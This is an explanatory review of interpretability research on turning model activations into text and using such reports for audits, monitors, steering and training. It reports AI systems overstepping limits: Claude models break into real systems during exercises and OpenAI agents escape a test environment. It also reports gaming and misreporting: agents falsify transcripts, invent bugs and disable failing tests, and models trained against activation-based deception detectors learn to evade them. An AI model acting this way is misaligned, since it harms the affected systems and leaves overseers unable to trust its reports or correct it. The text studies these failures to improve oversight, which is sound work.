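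Auditors that could search only the data from the first stage of training did better than auditors that could search all of it. Those with all the data tended to assume that the fault came from later training and looked there. Those with only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once. A text search is the better tool when the incriminating documents are available and easy to find.

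A win rate of 12–15% is much higher than 3%, but most audits still fail. Auditors can repeat the attempt, and if each run had an independent 13% chance of success, ten runs would include at least one success 75% of the time. Somebody would still have to recognise the right report among the ten.

A more serious limitation is that the results depend on which layer the NLA reads. The NLA that worked read from a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model, the usual depth for the Claude NLAs, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and training an NLA for each candidate would be expensive. Mentions of reward models also generally became more common as the NLA trained, with a spike halfway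 through training that the researchers couldn't explain.

The scoring also suits NLAs. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the auditors' reports using rules from an earlier version of the game, plus a new rule that gives credit for evidence from the target's internals. The researchers added this rule because the old ones gave such evidence too little credit. As a result, a description that labels the chocolate as a known bias can be almost enough to win the game. The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its description may have drawn on information about the invented study in its own weights rather than in the activation. That would still reveal something the target had learned, but it wouldn't show that the target was using this information when it suggested chocolate.

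### Audits and monitors at the end of 2026

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards safety work that can help within 6 to 18 months. Auditors have relied heavily on models' written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

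Lindsey writes that tools for translating activations into text are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor that wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary transcripts would raise 40,000 false alarms in every million, so its alarms would need a second check. Unlike probes, NLAs also take too much compute to run on every token.

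Investigations of real incidents have so far used activation evidence as supporting evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted such statements as evidence of what its models believed, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on them.

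The strongest evidence about Mythos 5 came from rerunning it with edited transcripts. Edits that made it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Interpretability analyses, a broader category than verbal reports, "weakly suggested" that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. New monitors that check the model's reasoning for sabotage and recklessness would also have missed the incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

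Outside investigators have had access to less evidence. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they relied on about 1,300 transcripts, and that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions activations or interpretability. METR couldn't query the main model involved. It found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This is a good reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on what the agents wrote.

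METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to employees and a wide range of transcripts. All the NLA findings about Claude described above come from Anthropic. Other researchers can use the NLAs Anthropic released for open models, but they can't repeat the measurements on Claude without access to its activations.

Other laboratories are working on the same problems, often with different tools. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes a similar turn towards practical safety problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) uses probes to detect models that cheat to earn a reward. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) describes a plan at the research organisation Transluce for a model that answers questions about another model, such as whether it has an objective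 it wouldn't admit to. The planned model would learn from many experiments on the other model, so its training would be more like training on CHIVE's results than like an NLA's training.

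## Using reports to guide or control the system

Some designs use the report directly, as an input to the system while it runs or as a target during training, without an auditor reading it and deciding what to do. This can improve the system's behaviour even if the report is neither accurate nor readable. It can also improve the report without changing the behaviour.

### Giving an agent a description of its own attention

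Some of the clearest tests of a returned report come from attention schema theory. In this theory, attention is the process by which a few signals win the competition for the brain's resources. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, propose that a simplified model of attention helps the brain control it, much as a model of the body helps the brain control movement. They also propose that this model, the attention schema, leads people to conclude that they have subjective experience. Researchers can test the claim about control on a machine without settling the claim about subjective experience.

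Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained a small network to play catch. A ball falls through a grid of 10 by 10 pixels in ten time steps, first diagonally and then straight down, and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom row to catch it. Noise covers the grid except for a movable "spotlight" of 3 by 3 pixels, which the agent has to keep on the ball. Each noisy pixel without the ball has a 50% chance of being black at each step. The agent gains half a point for each step with the ball in the spotlight and loses half a point otherwise. It gains two points for a catch and loses two for a miss.

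The attention schema is a second grid in which a black square marks the spotlight's current position. It contains no information about the ball. The reporter here is a fixed rule that copies the position, so the report is always accurate. The agent receives the report as an extra input.

After 150,000 training games, the agent kept the ball in the spotlight about 85% of the time (a tracking score of about 3.5 out of 5) and caught about 70% of the balls (a catching score of about 0.8 out of 2). When the researchers blanked the second grid during test games, both scores fell sharply. The drop might have occurred only because the agent had come to depend on an input it was used to, so they also trained agents with the second grid blank from the start. These agents kept the ball in the spotlight only about 54% of the time, a tracking score of about 0.4, and were also much worse at catching.

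An agent given the blank grid could still, in principle, find the spotlight, because it is the one clean patch in a noisy picture. The schema made the spotlight's location explicit, which made the task much easier to learn. Wilterson and Graziano concede that a larger network, or one trained for much longer, might have learned the task without the schema.

#### A useful report that is a poor description

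In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) asked whether an agent would develop a schema by itself. In their version of the game, the square in the second grid started at the spotlight's position, but the agent then moved the two separately and earned nothing for keeping them together. The table converts the average scores into percentages.

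| Version | Time with the ball in the spotlight | Balls caught |
|---|---|---|
| Agent moves the square itself | 97% | 93% |
| Same agent, but the square moves at random | 62% | 49% |
| New agent trained without a square | 45% | 29% |
| New agent with an accurate copy of the spotlight's position | 97% | 94% |

The agent learned to use the square and did as well with it as with an accurate copy, even though the square was often in a different column from the spotlight. When Piefke and colleagues trained a separate network to work out the spotlight's exact position, it was right 60% of the time from the noisy picture, 61% from the square and 81% from both, because the square's hints complemented the picture. A person who took the square for the spotlight's position would often have been wrong, so a system's successful use of a report is not evidence that people can take the report literally.

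The square helped most at intermediate levels of noise. When every pixel outside the spotlight is black, the spotlight is obvious from the picture, so a report of its position adds little. The researchers also did part of the agent's work by fixing the square's size, starting place and possible moves.

### Judging the attention of others

According to the theory, a model of one's own attention should also help a person understand other people's attention. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) compared five arrangements of attention and its control in games where agents cooperate to avoid ghosts or clean a maze. The best arrangement had a component that learned to predict the agent's attention and could switch parts of it off, but its advantage was marginal and the results were preliminary.

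In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) directly tested how well networks judge attention. They trained networks to sort pictures, for example into golf balls and garbage trucks. Some networks had a schema, meaning they also learned to predict their own attention, the set of numbers that determines how strongly each part of the picture influences the others. The researchers recorded these numbers, shuffled half of the recordings, and trained a second network to tell the real recordings from the shuffled ones, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

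| | Judged network has a schema | Judged network has none |
|---|---|---|
| Judging network has a schema | 80.9% | 54.6% |
| Judging network has none | 70.6% | 52.8% |

The judge did somewhat better with a schema, and much better when the network it was judging had one. Farrell and colleagues suggest that a network's attention becomes more regular when the network learns to predict it. But the schema component also sets some attention values to zero, which the networks without a schema don't do, and these gaps may make a pattern easier to tell from a shuffled one regardless of what the network has learned about itself.

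In a second task, two networks coloured a picture together. On each turn they chose pixels without knowing each other's current choice, and they lost reward where their choices overlapped. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91 and pairs without a schema 1.76. But a schema did not significantly affect how well networks sorted pictures or how well they learned a second sorting task after the first. These null results make it less likely that the schema helped only by making the network larger, and suggest that its benefits are limited to tasks that require predicting attention.

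### Networks that become easier to predict

Networks that predict their own activations while they classify images or text learn from their reports without receiving them as input. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained such networks to minimise

*L* = *w*₁ × (classification error) + *w*₂ × ‖*â* − *a*‖² / *n*

Here *a* is the list of *n* activations, *â* is the network's prediction of them, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ set the importance of each task. Both *a* and *â* depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce the second term by improving the prediction or by making the activations easier to predict.

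The researchers expected the second effect to make the networks simpler. After removing the self-prediction outputs, they measured simplicity in two ways. One was the spread of the weights in the last layer. If most of these weights are close to zero, the network is effectively using fewer of them.

The other measure, the real log canonical threshold, reflects how precisely training has to set the weights. As ε shrinks, the volume of weight settings whose error is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the threshold. If a network has one weight *w* and its error is *w*², the acceptable range is 2ε^(1/2) wide, so λ is 1/2. If the error is *w*⁴, the range is 2ε^(1/4) wide, so λ is 1/4. The second network counts as simpler because its weight can be set less precisely.

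Premakumar and colleagues tested self-prediction on three tasks: recognising handwritten digits, sorting small colour photographs, and deciding whether a film review is positive. Self-prediction reduced both measures on all three. The threshold usually fell further when self-prediction was given more weight in training. Accuracy changed little in most cases and rose slightly on film reviews. However, the smallest digit networks failed to learn their main task when self-prediction was given a very high weight.

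#### Predictable and understandable

*Self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, a forum post about these experiments, suggests that simpler models may also be easier to interpret. A commenter objected that the network might not be modelling itself, since it could always predict zero and shrink its activations towards zero.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the predictions are (2, 5), which gives an average squared error of 1. If the network makes all four numbers ten times smaller, the error falls to 0.01, although the predictions are proportionally just as far off. The researchers replied that their error term does resemble a penalty on large activations but also depends on how the activations vary together. They agreed that comparing the two directly was a good idea.

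The narrower spread of weights is some evidence that the network didn't simply shrink its activations, since smaller activations need larger weights in the next layer to give equally confident answers. But the network could have become less confident without its accuracy changing.

Even if the network really does become simpler, a person might not find it easier to understand, because being predictable to its own output layer is a weak requirement. The medical model's activations could be very regular, and its diagnosis could still follow the patient's guess through a combination of numbers that nobody recognises as the guess. Another commenter asked whether the researchers would test the networks with existing interpretability methods, which they had not yet done.

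### Steering towards a desired answer

If a reporter answers in words, researchers can choose the answer they want and change the target until the reporter gives it. Pan and colleagues steer models this way with the reporter they trained for LatentQA. They write a question and a desired answer, then calculate the same loss they used to train the reporter, which falls as the desired answer becomes more probable. They keep the reporter's weights fixed and backpropagate the loss through the reporter to the activations it received and the part of the target that produced them. This gives a direction in which to change the target.

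Suppose the medical model's activation (*h*₁, *h*₂) is (1, 0.5). The reporter's probability of answering "yes" to "Is the model deferring to the patient?" is σ(2*h*₁ − *h*₂) = σ(1.5), or 0.82. If the desired answer is "no", the loss falls fastest in the direction (−2, 1). A step of moderate size in that direction changes the activation to (0.18, 0.91) and lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.37.

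This method is convenient because a sentence is enough to specify the change. Steering with an edited NLA description also uses text, but someone first has to find a description that mentions the relevant state. Pan and colleagues used their method to reduce social bias in a model, among other things. They also report that it can produce behaviour that didn't appear in the reporter's training.

The loss measures only what the reporter would answer. In the example, the model may well stop deferring if its diagnosis depends on the first number, which fell from 1 to 0.18. But if the diagnosis depends on neither number, the patient gets the same diagnosis as before, even though the reporter's answer still changes from "yes" to "no". A changed answer is therefore no evidence that the steering worked, and researchers have to check the target's behaviour separately.

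*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists generalisation among LatentQA's technical challenges. This is probably a bigger problem for steering than for reading, because each steering step moves the activations towards whatever makes the reporter produce the desired answer, which can include unusual activations that the reporter describes incorrectly.

### Teaching a model what it would say

Another way to change a model is to train it on what it would say about a situation if asked. Gurnee and colleagues introduced this method, *counterfactual reflection training*, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Their earlier experiments suggested that Claude's silent reasoning relies on the J-space, the part of its activity that it is ready to put into words. If so, changing what the model would say about a situation should also change how it reasons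 in that situation when nobody asks.

The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten thousand tasks from its usual training environments, stopped it at a random point in each, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" In some cases the model had already done something wrong, in others it had the opportunity to, and the rest were random.

The same model then wrote a reflection of two to four paragraphs, given twenty principles sampled from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In one example, the model had disabled part of a program to silence a failing test, and it called this deceptive in its reflection. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone. They trained it only on the words of the reflection, so the training included no practice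 at completing the tasks more honestly.

Neither evaluation included a request to reflect. The first used 27 long transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one by editing the code. The model had to continue each transcript with a short progress report. The second used 100 role-plays in which hidden instructions told the model to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to charge higher fees. A language model graded five answers per case on a scale from 0 (openly admitting the fabrication or disclosing the instructions) to 1 (full deception).

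To check whether the new J-space contents caused the improvement, the researchers selected words about ethics and reflection that had become more prominent there, such as "honestly" and "truth". They then removed the corresponding directions from the activations, 176 for the first test and 63 for the second.

| Model | Invented bugs | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.38 |
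| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training, directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

On the first test, removing the directions undid nearly all of the improvement and had no effect on the original model. This is strong evidence that the improvement depended on those directions. The second result is less clear because removing the directions also made the original model more deceptive, by 0.10, so only about 0.08 of the trained model's 0.18 rise in deception seems specific to the training. Even without them, the trained model remained much more honest than the original. Gurnee and colleagues think the rest of the improvement depends on J-space words outside their list or on changes their lens doesn't capture.

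Both tests measure honesty in one fairly small model, so they don't show how far the method extends. The removal experiment also can't show whether the model needed reflections on particular situations or would have improved after reading a similar amount of ethical text.

The reflections also describe what the model ought to consider rather than what it had been thinking, because it wrote them with a list of principles in view. The training then brought its behaviour closer to the reflections. This meets part of Belinda Li's causal requirement, that a change in a model's description of itself should change its behaviour. But the training makes later reflections less useful as evidence, because the model has learned to write a principled reflection even about a task where it has cheated.

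### When training rewards the report

Reflection training could have taught the model to write good reflections while still hiding invented bugs. Any training that rewards the content of reports carries this risk, because the reward depends directly on the report and only indirectly on the behaviour.

Suppose the medical model gains 1 point of approval by deferring to a patient and loses 2 whenever a monitor detects it. If the monitor detects 80% of cases, deferring earns 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6 on average, so the model does better by not deferring. But if training produces a form of deference that the monitor detects only 30% of the time, that form earns 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 on average, and further training strengthens it. The monitor will then raise fewer alarms, just as it would if the model had stopped deferring.

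Bazzani and Mossing's verbalizer, which became vague under a penalty for false claims, is a mild example of evasion. Experiments from February 2026 show a more serious kind. Researchers trained models in a realistic coding environment and penalised them when a detector found signs of deception in their activations. Some models continued to deceive, but their internal representations changed so that the detector no longer responded. Others kept writing deceptive text but added justifications that got it past the detector.

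However, the researchers could suppress both kinds of evasion by combining the detector's penalty with a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the same Kullback–Leibler divergence used to keep NLA descriptions fluent. One likely reason is that a model has to change a lot to disguise its deception but may already be able to give the honest answer.

Experiments with lie detectors in 2025 supported the same conclusion. Training with a detector reduced deception when the detector caught a large share of the lies, the penalty for moving away from the original model was strong, and the models learned from answers collected beforehand. Otherwise, training could teach the models to evade the detector. A model that learns from its own new attempts has more chances to produce a lie that the detector misses.

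Ordinary safety training can have a similar result even without a detector, because it also rewards only what the trainers look at. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. Safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent. The researchers applied the Jacobian lens to the start of its answers to 40 ordinary coding requests. The lens still showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", though less prominently than before the safety training. It showed almost no such words in a comparison model without the misaligned training.

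The safety training hadn't rewarded the model for what the lens showed, which is probably one reason the lens still revealed a problem. This is an argument for keeping some methods of reading a model out of its training and using them to check the result. Such a check also needs the right inputs, since the lens showed no sign of deception in any version of the model on requests unrelated to code.
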